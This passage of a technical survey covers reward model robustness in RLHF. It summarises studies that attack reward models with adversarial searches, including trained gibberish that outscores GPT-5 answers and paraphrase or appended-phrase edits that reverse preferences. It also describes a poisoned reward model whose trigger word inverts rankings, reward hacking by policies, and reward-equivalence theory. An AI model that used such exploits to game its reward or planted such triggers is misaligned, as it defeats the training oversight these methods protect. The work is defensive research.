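The language model that does the rewriting first lists the attributes that make an answer to a question good, then changes one at a time and as little else as possible. For example, it might put a wrong dose into a good answer about a medicine, and the original is then labeled as the better answer for training. It might also make a poor answer clearer, in which case the rewrite is labeled as better. The researchers keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or without confidence, because the others would add little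 to the training.

The theoretical argument for this concerns an idealised case in which every attribute is either present or absent and each rewrite flips exactly one of the attributes that matter. Under these and some further assumptions, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on how many attributes matter and grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant ones. Real rewrites can change several attributes at once. For example, a clearer answer is often also longer, and the ties are partly meant to correct for this.

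The original reWordBench data had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with help from its authors. Their best model, built on Gemma-2-9B and comparing two responses directly, beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 edits. A second run used a weaker language model for the rewriting and gives a full set of averages:

| Training method | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
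|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM, an earlier augmentation method | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Unlike the paraphrase penalty, CROME raises average accuracy on both the original and the edited items. This makes it a clearly better reward model, but only a slightly less brittle one. The edits still lower its accuracy by 17 points, compared with 18 for RRM and 21 for standard training. In the main run, the relative loss was also similar, at 19.8% for CROME and 21.5% for RRM.

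The researchers tried replacing their ties on unrelated questions with paraphrase ties, which helped, but less on RewardBench. They caution that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's content, and that the variety it produces does not resemble the variety a reward model is used on. The best results on reWordBench came from a third kind of tie, in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style.

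CROME also helped with choosing among several responses. With 4 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice to the standard model's in 28% of cases and the reverse in 14%, with the rest tied. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The margin grew because ties became rarer, while CROME's share of the untied cases stayed at about two thirds.

### Testing for a systematic loss of confidence

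A two-point drop in accuracy on one set of examples could be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs a statistical test for each edit and replaces accuracy with a more sensitive measure, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. It computes this probability for each pair $i$ before the edit ($M_i$) and after it ($M_i'$). If an edit shrinks the score gap from 2 to 0.2, the ranking stays the same but the probability falls from 88% to 55%.

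The next step is to take the difference for every pair and compare its average with its spread:

$$\Delta_i = M_i - M_i', \qquad \hat e = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(\Delta)}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)}, \qquad \hat t = \hat e\,\sqrt N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $\hat e$ is the effect size. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect size is 0.25, and with 100 pairs $\hat t$ is 2.5.

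To judge whether 2.5 is unusual, we compare it with the values we would expect if the edit had no systematic effect. In that case, a fall of 0.1 on some pair would be just as likely as a rise of 0.1, so the program flips the sign of each $\Delta_i$ at random, recomputes $\hat t$, and repeats this many times. If 4 of 999 sign-flipped data sets give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$.

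The researchers tested 26 reward models on ten edits each, for 260 tests in all. At the 5% level, about 13 tests would come out positive even if the edits had no effect on any model. The researchers therefore include a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. A model fails an edit if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses.

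Five of the edits alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a random web link. The other five alter the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or both translating and formatting it. On chat items, 22 of the 26 models lost confidence significantly under at least one edit. Translation affected all 22, and synonyms affected 20. According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both the prompt and response sides, but its table of results shows 15.

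Translation is a questionable test of brittleness. Someone who asks in English and gets two answers in another language may find both equally useless, so a reward model's preference between them could reasonably weaken. Score changes caused by swapping in synonyms are harder to justify, and they are consistent with the paraphrase results in reWordBench.

Reward models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. This seems to contradict reWordBench, where the model with standard training lost the most on reasoning items (20.7 points). The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues designed several of their edits specifically to mislead a model about code or mathematics, while Zang and colleagues applied the same general edits to every subject.

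Standardised effect sizes can make a small change look large. An edit that lowered confidence by exactly one percentage point on every pair would have an enormous effect size, because the change would not vary across pairs. The test can also easily miss a change from one large score gap to another, which matters for training but barely moves the predicted preference.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether measured risk predicts how trained policies perform. They took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each, one in a clean setting and one with edited prompts and responses. GPT-5 compared the two. The riskier the reward model, the worse the policy trained with edits did against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. With only ten reward models, that figure is uncertain (a rough 95% interval runs from −0.56 to −0.97), and choosing models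 from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The policies also trained on the same chat data used to compute the risk scores. The result is still useful evidence that brittleness on a test carries over into training.

### Whether newer reward models are steadier

The best newer reward models are much harder to mislead with style. RM-Bench tests this with pairs of correct and incorrect responses that differ in length and formatting. In the hard version, the style favours the incorrect response. Liu (2025), in *RM-Bench*, reported that even the leading models of the time averaged 46.6% on this version, which is worse than guessing. The reward models introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) do far better, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares their results with those of older models.

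| Reward model | Style favours the correct response | Style favours the incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias 8B (older) | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B, 40 million comparisons | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The gap between the columns is 27 points for the older model and 4 for the best new one. Model size explains part of the difference, but the base model and the data also matter, since the three 8-billion-parameter models in the Skywork series have gaps of 22, 10 and 4 points.

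Zang and colleagues tested three successive Skywork models built on Llama-3.1 8B. The newest model's confidence rose when both responses were made longer or given Markdown, as in the results above. Its effect size for synonyms, however, was 0.45, compared with 0.38 and 0.44 for its predecessors. Effect sizes from different models aren't strictly comparable, but these show no sign of improvement.

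In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) varied the wording of the prompt. Each of their 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt for which it is the best choice. They wrote every prompt in three ways and counted how often a model put the four responses in the same order all three times. Skywork-V2 on Qwen3 8B, the most accurate scalar model, did so 58% of the time, compared with 1 in 576 by chance. The order changed in the other 42% of cases, but some of these changes are harmless, because one response is clearly the best for the prompt while the other three have no clear order.

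Large generative models did worse by this measure. When prompted to rank all four responses at once, Qwen3-235B kept the same order 16% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 10%, although Qwen3-235B matched the scalar model in accuracy. Scoring one response at a time raised consistency to 40% for Qwen3-235B and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but lowered their accuracy by 12 and 15 points. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from how the model is prompted to judge the responses.

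A generative model may also give different answers to the same prompt, and RMGAP's measure does not separate this from the effect of rewording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate the two in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 language models the same material under two differently worded instructions, repeated each request unchanged, and calculated the difference between the rate of agreement across wordings and the rate on repeats. Claude Haiku, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical and 79.2% when it was reworded, a drop of about 21 percentage points.

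Averaged over the models, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18 points for coherence ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, but by only 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses. Among recent models, the drop for ratings ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers did not have anyone independent confirm that the paired instructions ask for the same thing. The gap between the two tasks suggests that pairwise choices are a safer source of training rewards than numerical ratings, at least when the wording of the instruction might change.

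*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as judges of responses with altered layout or wording. On most of its benchmarks, blank lines and extra spaces did more harm than paraphrases, the reverse of the pattern in reWordBench. But these tests used only ten edited responses per benchmark, so a single changed verdict moves a score by 10 points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persist under paraphrasing when only one of two responses meets a particular user's requirements. Paraphrasing may do less damage when the responses differ in substance, which would fit the steadier results on mathematics and code.

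None of these 2026 studies runs the full set of reWordBench edits on the newest models, so older and newer models can only be compared using results from different tests. Those results suggest that the best scalar models are now much less sensitive to length and formatting, but they do not clearly show any drop in sensitivity to wording. Fixed lists of edits also reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) instead searches for responses that a reward model scores wrongly and trains the model on them, which improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average.

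## Searching for small edits that reverse a reward model's preference

Wu and colleagues chose the edits in reWordBench without looking at how a model scored any particular response, so their results show how reward models typically react to a given kind of change. A search fits the edit to the response. It tries many changes, keeps those that move the scores furthest in the wrong direction, and builds on them. If $E$ is a set of edits that leave the better response better, the two approaches estimate different quantities:

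$$\text{typical: } \Pr_i\big[\delta \text{ reverses pair } i\big] \text{ for one } \delta \in E, \qquad \text{worst case: } \Pr_i\big[\text{some } \delta \in E \text{ reverses pair } i\big].$$

The share of pairs that at least one edit in $E$ reverses can be far larger than the share that a single edit reverses. If each of 50 edits independently reverses 5% of pairs, then 92% of pairs have at least one edit that reverses them. Real edits overlap in their effects, which lowers that figure. A search tries only some of the edits in $E$, so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst case.

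Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, give an extreme example using the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama-3.1 8B, which did well on length and formatting in the tests above. They trained a language model to produce strings that this reward model scores highly, with a scrambling step that kept the strings from being ordinary language. The resulting gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for reference answers from GPT-5, and all 800 samples beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4, so a test with random strings alone would have missed this failure.

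Ordinary policy training is unlikely to produce such strings, because it includes a KL penalty and this search did not. With $\beta = 0.5$, a score advantage of 26 points multiplies a response's odds by about $10^{23}$. But if the reference model gives each of 2,048 tokens a probability of one in ten, the string's initial probability is $10^{-2048}$. Small edits to fluent text are a more practical concern, since the edited version can be about as probable under the reference model as the original.

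### Reversals in ordinary reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a search for such edits in two Skywork-V2 models and Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. The researchers used 2,312 response pairs from Anthropic's data on harmless responses, and pairs built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models. They edited only pairs that the model had ranked correctly to begin with.

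In the paraphrase search, a program calculates which words most affect the scores, and GPT-4o is told to reword them without changing the meaning. This repeats until the ranking reverses or 15 rounds have passed. The other method appends a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five combinations. The last two columns give the share of initially correct rankings that each method reversed.

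| Reward model | Data | Correct at first | Paraphrasing reversed | Added phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
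| Beaver-7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The restriction to correct rankings makes sense, since an edit can't make a ranking wrong if it already is. But it also means that each model was tested on a different set of pairs, and some of those sets are unusual. Beaver-7B's accuracy of 53.0% is close to chance, so many of its correct rankings were probably luck, with small score gaps that almost any edit could close.

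On TruthfulQA, all three models did much worse than guessing. The researchers labelled a generated answer as the worse one whenever its automatically measured similarity to the reference answers was too low, so some of those labels may be wrong. I put little weight on the TruthfulQA rates.

It is also doubtful that every edited response was still the better of the two. In one of the study's examples, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better becomes a chattier one that opens with "Wow" and keeps almost none of the original wording. The change of tone in such a full rewrite might matter to a reader. A person could also reasonably mark down an answer that ends with a warning about its own reliability. The harmlessness results still show that a search can reverse a third or more of a good reward model's correct rankings, but some of those reversals may be defensible.

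Other researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of the training examples for the study's fourth model, Poisoned-Reward-7B, so that a trigger word in the prompt inverts its preferences. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the model's correct rankings on harmlessness and 96.9% on TruthfulQA, which shows that the sabotage worked but is not evidence about ordinary models. Paraphrasing and added phrases reversed only 24% to 31% of its rankings, less than for any of the ordinary models. Before the edits, it had also ranked more pairs correctly than the ordinary models had (73.9% on harmlessness and 63.6% on TruthfulQA).

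### Detecting and undoing reversals from internal features

The researchers then looked for traces of the edits inside the models. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity $h$ as a long list of features $z$, few of which are active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e).$$

Here the list has 16,384 features. A second layer reconstructs $h$ from $z$, and training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

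For each pair, the researchers averaged the features over each response's tokens, then trained a small classifier on the absolute difference between the two averages to tell reversed pairs from unedited ones. On paraphrased harmlessness pairs, the classifier was 94.6% accurate for the Llama-based Skywork model. The same classifier was 50.9% accurate when using the raw activity instead, which is about chance.

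This may overstate what the features show about reversals. The classifier never had to separate edits that reversed a ranking from edits that failed to, so it could have succeeded by detecting GPT-4o's style. When the researchers used Claude to write the paraphrases, accuracy fell to 72.5%. The comparison with raw activity is also uneven, because the autoencoder applies its nonlinear step to each token before averaging. A random layer of the same size, applied at the same point, would have been a useful control.

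The study tests two repairs that do not retrain the reward model. One suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most under the edits. The other adds a learned correction, a weighted sum of the normalised features, to each score. The correction is trained to restore the right order on edited pairs and to stay near zero on unedited ones. The table shows the share of reversed harmlessness pairs that each repair restored, followed by the share of unedited pairs that stayed correct.

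| Reward model | Edit | Suppressing features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | Paraphrase | 29.5%, 85.8% | 20.5%, 93.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | Added phrases | 25.2%, 83.9% | 81.3%, 96.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | Paraphrase | 44.0%, 76.8% | 33.3%, 93.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | Added phrases | 60.5%, 74.8% | 95.2%, 93.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 25.5%, 92.3% | 65.3%, 85.2% |
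| Beaver-7B | Added phrases | 39.3%, 91.4% | 100%, 86.8% |

The learned correction works well against added phrases, and it still reversed 68.7% of the preference changes on the Llama-based model when the phrases were not in its training data. Suppressing features is a cruder method, and it lowered the Qwen-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 83% to about 60%.

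The paraphrase results are weaker than they look. The search stops as soon as a ranking reverses, so many reversed pairs probably have a score gap just below zero, and any disturbance will return some of them to their original order. A control on the poisoned model supports this. Suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8% of its paraphrased pairs, almost as many as suppressing the selected features did (35.4%). The selected features did matter for the planted trigger, where suppressing them restored 95.1% of pairs and suppressing random ones restored 14.1%.

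### Training on the responses a search finds

A more direct remedy is to add the search's results to the training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search over whole responses, not small edits. They train a policy to write responses that one reward model, $R_1$, scores highly and a second, $R_2$, scores low. The policy's reward is

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

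where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. Responses below that threshold earn less than any response above it.

The weight $\lambda$ strongly affects which responses the search favours. Suppose one response scores 5 and 1 from the two models, and another scores 1 and −2, with zero as the average. With $\lambda = 1$, the first gets a total of 4 and the second 3, so the search favours a response that both models rate above average. With $\lambda = 10$, the totals are −5 and 21, so the search favours the second response, which only one model rates above average. In a test where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, equal weights cut the search's success rate from 93% to 16%.

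The search worked on three large reward models. Human judges agreed that the responses it found were worse than ordinary ones, despite their higher scores, in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27B model, 83% for Nvidia's 70B model and 79% for Nvidia's 340B model. Each figure comes from about 50 pairs. Skywork's model rewarded responses that merely repeated the prompt, Nvidia's 70B model tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

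To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each response found by the search with an ordinary one, labeled the ordinary one as better, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then searched again using the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

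Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a standard one. In the test with a known stand-in for the true reward, the repair made the best policy only slightly better, and its main benefit was that quality declined much less with further training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that benchmark would not have revealed most of the benefit. The whole procedure takes about three times as much computation as standard training.

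This search looks for bad responses with high scores. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* also looks for good responses with low scores, by steering a well-behaved policy towards text that the reward model rates poorly. Random edits and prompted rewrites produced many overrated bad responses but few underrated good ones, which suggests that underrated good responses are easy to miss without a search.

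### Whether disagreement between reward models reveals errors

Bukharin and colleagues' method assumes that a response is probably bad if two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. When they checked this against the stand-in for the true reward, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the responses that the search found. Disagreement is therefore informative mainly when it is large. Part of the −0.70 probably reflects the way the search works, though. It holds the first model's score high and pushes the second's down, so disagreement among these responses largely tracks the second model's score.

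Errors that both models share are a bigger problem. Write each model's score as the true reward plus a shared error $s$ and an error of its own, $e_1$ or $e_2$. Then

$$\hat R_1 - \hat R_2 = (R + s + e_1) - (R + s + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

An error that two reward models share cancels out when their scores are compared. If both overrate long answers by 3 points, they agree perfectly even though both are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about any group of automatic judges.

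Reward models are also likely to share errors on the kinds of responses a search tends to find. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move to responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Combining several models helps in some cases, including one of McKinney and colleagues' control tasks. But in Bukharin and colleagues' test with the stand-in, the two reward models differed only in the random seed that ordered their data, so they probably shared many errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss responses that every model overrates.

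### What a failed search proves

A search that finds no edit that reverses a model's preference may have tried too few edits. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a document retriever, which scores passages by relevance to a query, to resist small character and word edits. After the training, a modest search succeeded on 9% of passages, down from 72%, but a search that could try 16 times as many edits succeeded on 78%.

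Their results for reward models are similar. With the larger budget, three kinds of search made a rejected response outscore the chosen one in 93% to 99% of cases. Training on a mixture of attacks lowered the success rate to 63% for character and word edits, but only to 97% for replacements suggested by a language model. Training the model to score paraphrases alike, much as Wu and colleagues did, hardly helped against any of the three. Resistance to one kind of edit often fails to carry over to another, so the two successful rounds in Bukharin and colleagues' work do not guarantee resistance to a different search.

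A successful search does not always expose an error in the reward model. These searches may make hundreds of changes. In one example, the edited half of a harmful answer ends by stating that such content is illegal, so a higher score for that text could be reasonable.

A reward model can be useful without withstanding all of these searches, because policy training is a weaker search. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal length, human judges counted only 18% to 24% of its responses as successful attacks, far fewer than for the dedicated search. Tamber and colleagues found that partial resistance helps. A language-model judge preferred policies trained with their hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and policies trained with the standard one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied.

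A mathematical guarantee would be stronger than any failed search. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive one for a response's advantage $A_j$, which is its score minus the average score of the responses sampled for the same prompt. The sign of the advantage decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. If $h_j$ is the input to the reward model's last layer and $\bar h$ its average over those responses, changing the last layer's weights by a distance $\epsilon$ can shift the advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. The sign is therefore safe as long as

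$$\epsilon < \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

With an advantage of 0.6 and a distance of 3, no change to the reward model's weights smaller than 0.2 can flip the advantage's sign. Ono and colleagues make responses whose sign is easy to flip count less in policy training, and the resulting policies beat the alternatives in most of their tests. But the guarantee covers only changes to the weights, so a small edit to the text could still move $h_j$ a long way.

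## When two different reward functions are equivalent

The obvious way to measure the error in a learned reward function is to subtract it from the true one. Taking the difference on every transition, squaring, adding and taking the square root gives the $L_2$ distance:

$$L_2(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\sum_{s,a,s'}\big(R_1(s,a,s')-R_2(s,a,s')\big)^2}.$$

In the cliff grid the agent can make 148 different moves. Eleven of them lead off the cliff and have a reward of −100, and the other 137 have a reward of −1. If $R$ is this reward function, the $L_2$ distance between $R$ and $100R$ is about 32,900. Yet both rank all policies the same way, because multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every return by 100. The distance between $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ is only 0.66, but they rank policies in opposite order. The agent should walk to the goal under the first and step off the cliff as often as it can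 under the second. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects the $L_2$ distance for both reasons.

A useful comparison has to ignore differences that have no effect on which policies are better. That requires knowing exactly which differences those are.

### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant $c > 0$. This also multiplies every return by $c$, so the order of the policies stays the same.

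Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer starts from a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. The new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent collects the (discounted) potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the additions sum to

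$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the trajectory ends in a terminal state with potential 0. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies can't change.

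In the cliff grid, with $\gamma = 1$, let $\Phi(s)$ be minus the number of steps on the shortest safe route from $s$ to the goal, so the start has potential −13. A step towards the goal earns $-1+1=0$ and a step away earns $-1-1=-2$.

| Behaviour | Original return | Shaped return | Regret under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, 13 steps | −13 | 0 | 0 |
| Route along the top row, 17 steps | −17 | −4 | 4 |
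| One fall, then the short route | −113 | −100 | 100 |

The shaped reward is much more informative at each step, which is why designers use shaping. It may also change how quickly a learner reaches the optimal policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as starting them with different initial estimates of how good each action is. So training on equivalent rewards can go differently even though the optimal policy is the same.

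A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can make a bad policy optimal. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Stepping back and forth then earns $-1+2=1$ every two moves, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses of this type. They also prove that potential shaping is the only safe addition if one knows nothing about the environment. As Gleave and colleagues state the result, for some reward and some transition probabilities, any other addition will leave none of the original optimal policies optimal.

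Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping, with $\Phi(s) = c/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere, if $\gamma < 1$ and the task never ends. In a task that ends, the terminal state must have potential 0, so adding a constant can change the optimal policy. If every step in the cliff grid earned 2 more, a safe step would be worth +1 and the agent would earn more by never finishing.

The last of the three changes, S'-redistribution, concerns chance. When an action can lead to several next states, a policy's expected return depends only on the average reward over them. Two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state and action,

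$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big].$$

If a move has even odds of ending in either of two squares, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to 5 and 5, or to 100 and −90. The definition also allows any reward for impossible transitions. The agent can't move directly from the start to the goal in the cliff grid, so a learned reward of a million for that jump would do no harm there.

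### The policy-ordering theorem

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor is below 1, and that the agent can reach every state. The shaping must use the environment's discount factor, and the redistribution must use its transition probabilities.

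The "if" half follows from the arguments above. For the "only if" half, write $\eta^\pi(s,a,s')$ for the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ makes a transition. The policy's expected return is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a,s'}\eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s'),$$

which is linear in $\eta^\pi$. Two linear functions that put all these points in the same order can only differ by a positive factor and a constant, so $J_1 = aJ_2 + b$. Scaling $R_2$ by $a$ and then shaping it with a potential of $-b$ at the starting states removes that difference. Now both rewards give every policy exactly the same return.

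The rest follows from counting dimensions. With three states and two actions, a reward function is a list of $3\times2\times3=18$ numbers. The vectors $\eta^\pi$ span 4 dimensions, so the reward functions that give every policy the same return as $R$ form a space of $18-4=14$ dimensions. S'-redistribution accounts for 12 of those, and shaping with an average starting potential of zero accounts for the other 2, so no other kind of change leaves every policy's return the same.

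If we also allow shaping that shifts all returns by a constant, 15 of the 18 dimensions have no effect on how policies are ranked, but an $L_2$ distance still counts differences in all 18.

### Same optimum, same ordering, same ordering everywhere

Reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense than the theorem's.

| What the two reward functions share | Changes that preserve it |
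|---|---|
| Optimal policies in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Ordering of all policies in one environment | Positive scaling, potential shaping, S'-redistribution |
| Ordering of all policies in every environment with the same discount factor | Positive scaling and potential shaping (plus some odd exceptions) |

Sharing optimal policies is a weak condition, because two reward functions can meet it and still rank other policies differently. In the cliff grid, changing the penalty for a fall from 100 to 50 leaves the optimal route the same but changes the ranking of worse policies. One such policy tosses a coin whenever it is at the start, then steps off the cliff on heads or follows the short route on tails. It falls once on average, so its expected return is −113 under the true reward and −63 under the altered one. A slow policy that takes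 81 safe steps gets −81 under both, so it ranks above the coin-tossing policy under the true reward but below it under the altered one. Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so the ranking of suboptimal policies affects which one developers end up with.

Skalse and Abate describe this freedom precisely. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for the value of each state. A reward function $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ if, for some such choice,

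$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. How far the other actions fall short is up to $R_2$. Only in an environment with a single state and two actions do the optimal policies always settle the whole ordering.

In the A, B, C example from Gleave and colleagues, the learned reward swaps the two worse states, B and C. It still meets the weak condition because it has the same optimal policy as the true reward, but the optimal policies differ once A becomes unreachable. Watching the trained agent would not have revealed the error before then, but comparing the whole ordering of policies would have, because the two rewards already ranked going to B and going to C differently.

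Even if two reward functions rank all policies the same way in one environment, they may rank them differently in another. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid where a move to the right lands directly to the right, or diagonally up or down from there, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for going right and −1 for going left, so they are equivalent and going right is best under either. If the floor is dry and every move lands straight ahead, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1, so the best directions are opposite.

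Changing the discount factor can cause the same problem. Shaping that gives an intermediate state a potential of 100 adds $100\gamma$ to the reward for entering it and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. With $\gamma=0.9$ these cancel, since $90-0.9\times100=0$. If a developer reuses the same reward with $\gamma=0.95$, passing through that state loses 5, which may be enough to change the agent's choice. The loss grows in proportion to the potential, so it can be arbitrarily large.

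Positive scaling and potential shaping with the right discount factor don't change how a reward function ranks policies, whatever the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that does not depend on the environment, so they call two reward functions equivalent only if these two changes can turn one into the other. This definition is very slightly too strict, as a counterexample from Skalse and Abate shows. Their first reward function gives 1 if a particular action in a particular state leaves the agent there and 0.5 if the agent moves. The second swaps those two numbers, and both give 0 for everything else. Scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. But the two functions rank all policies the same way in every environment, because that action has a positive expected reward under both, whatever the odds of staying, and nothing else is rewarded.

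### What demonstrations and comparisons can identify

If two reward functions would lead to exactly the same demonstrations or preferences, no amount of such data can distinguish them, so the reward is only partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply and a correct model of the person providing it.

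| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
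| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments much more |

It may seem strange that noisy data identify more than perfect data. A noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action and negative for the others, by the amount of return they lose. With $\beta=1$ and two actions, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. The error rate reveals the size of the gap. An optimal demonstrator picks the better action every time in both cases. (This $\beta$ measures the demonstrator's precision and is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.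 Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects behaviour, so if $\beta$ is unknown, the scale is too.)

Unlimited data is an unrealistic assumption here. At the start of the cliff grid, stepping off the cliff is 100 worse than stepping up. A demonstrator with $\beta=1$ would make that mistake about once in $e^{100}$ visits, or once in $e^{50}$ if the penalty were 50. In either case the mistake would not appear in any real dataset, so in practice the size of the penalty remains as unknown as it is with a perfect demonstrator.

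Comparisons have the same weakness. If raters prefer one option 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a score gap of 2. Assuming that raters also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues did, the same 88% implies a gap of about 2.5. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

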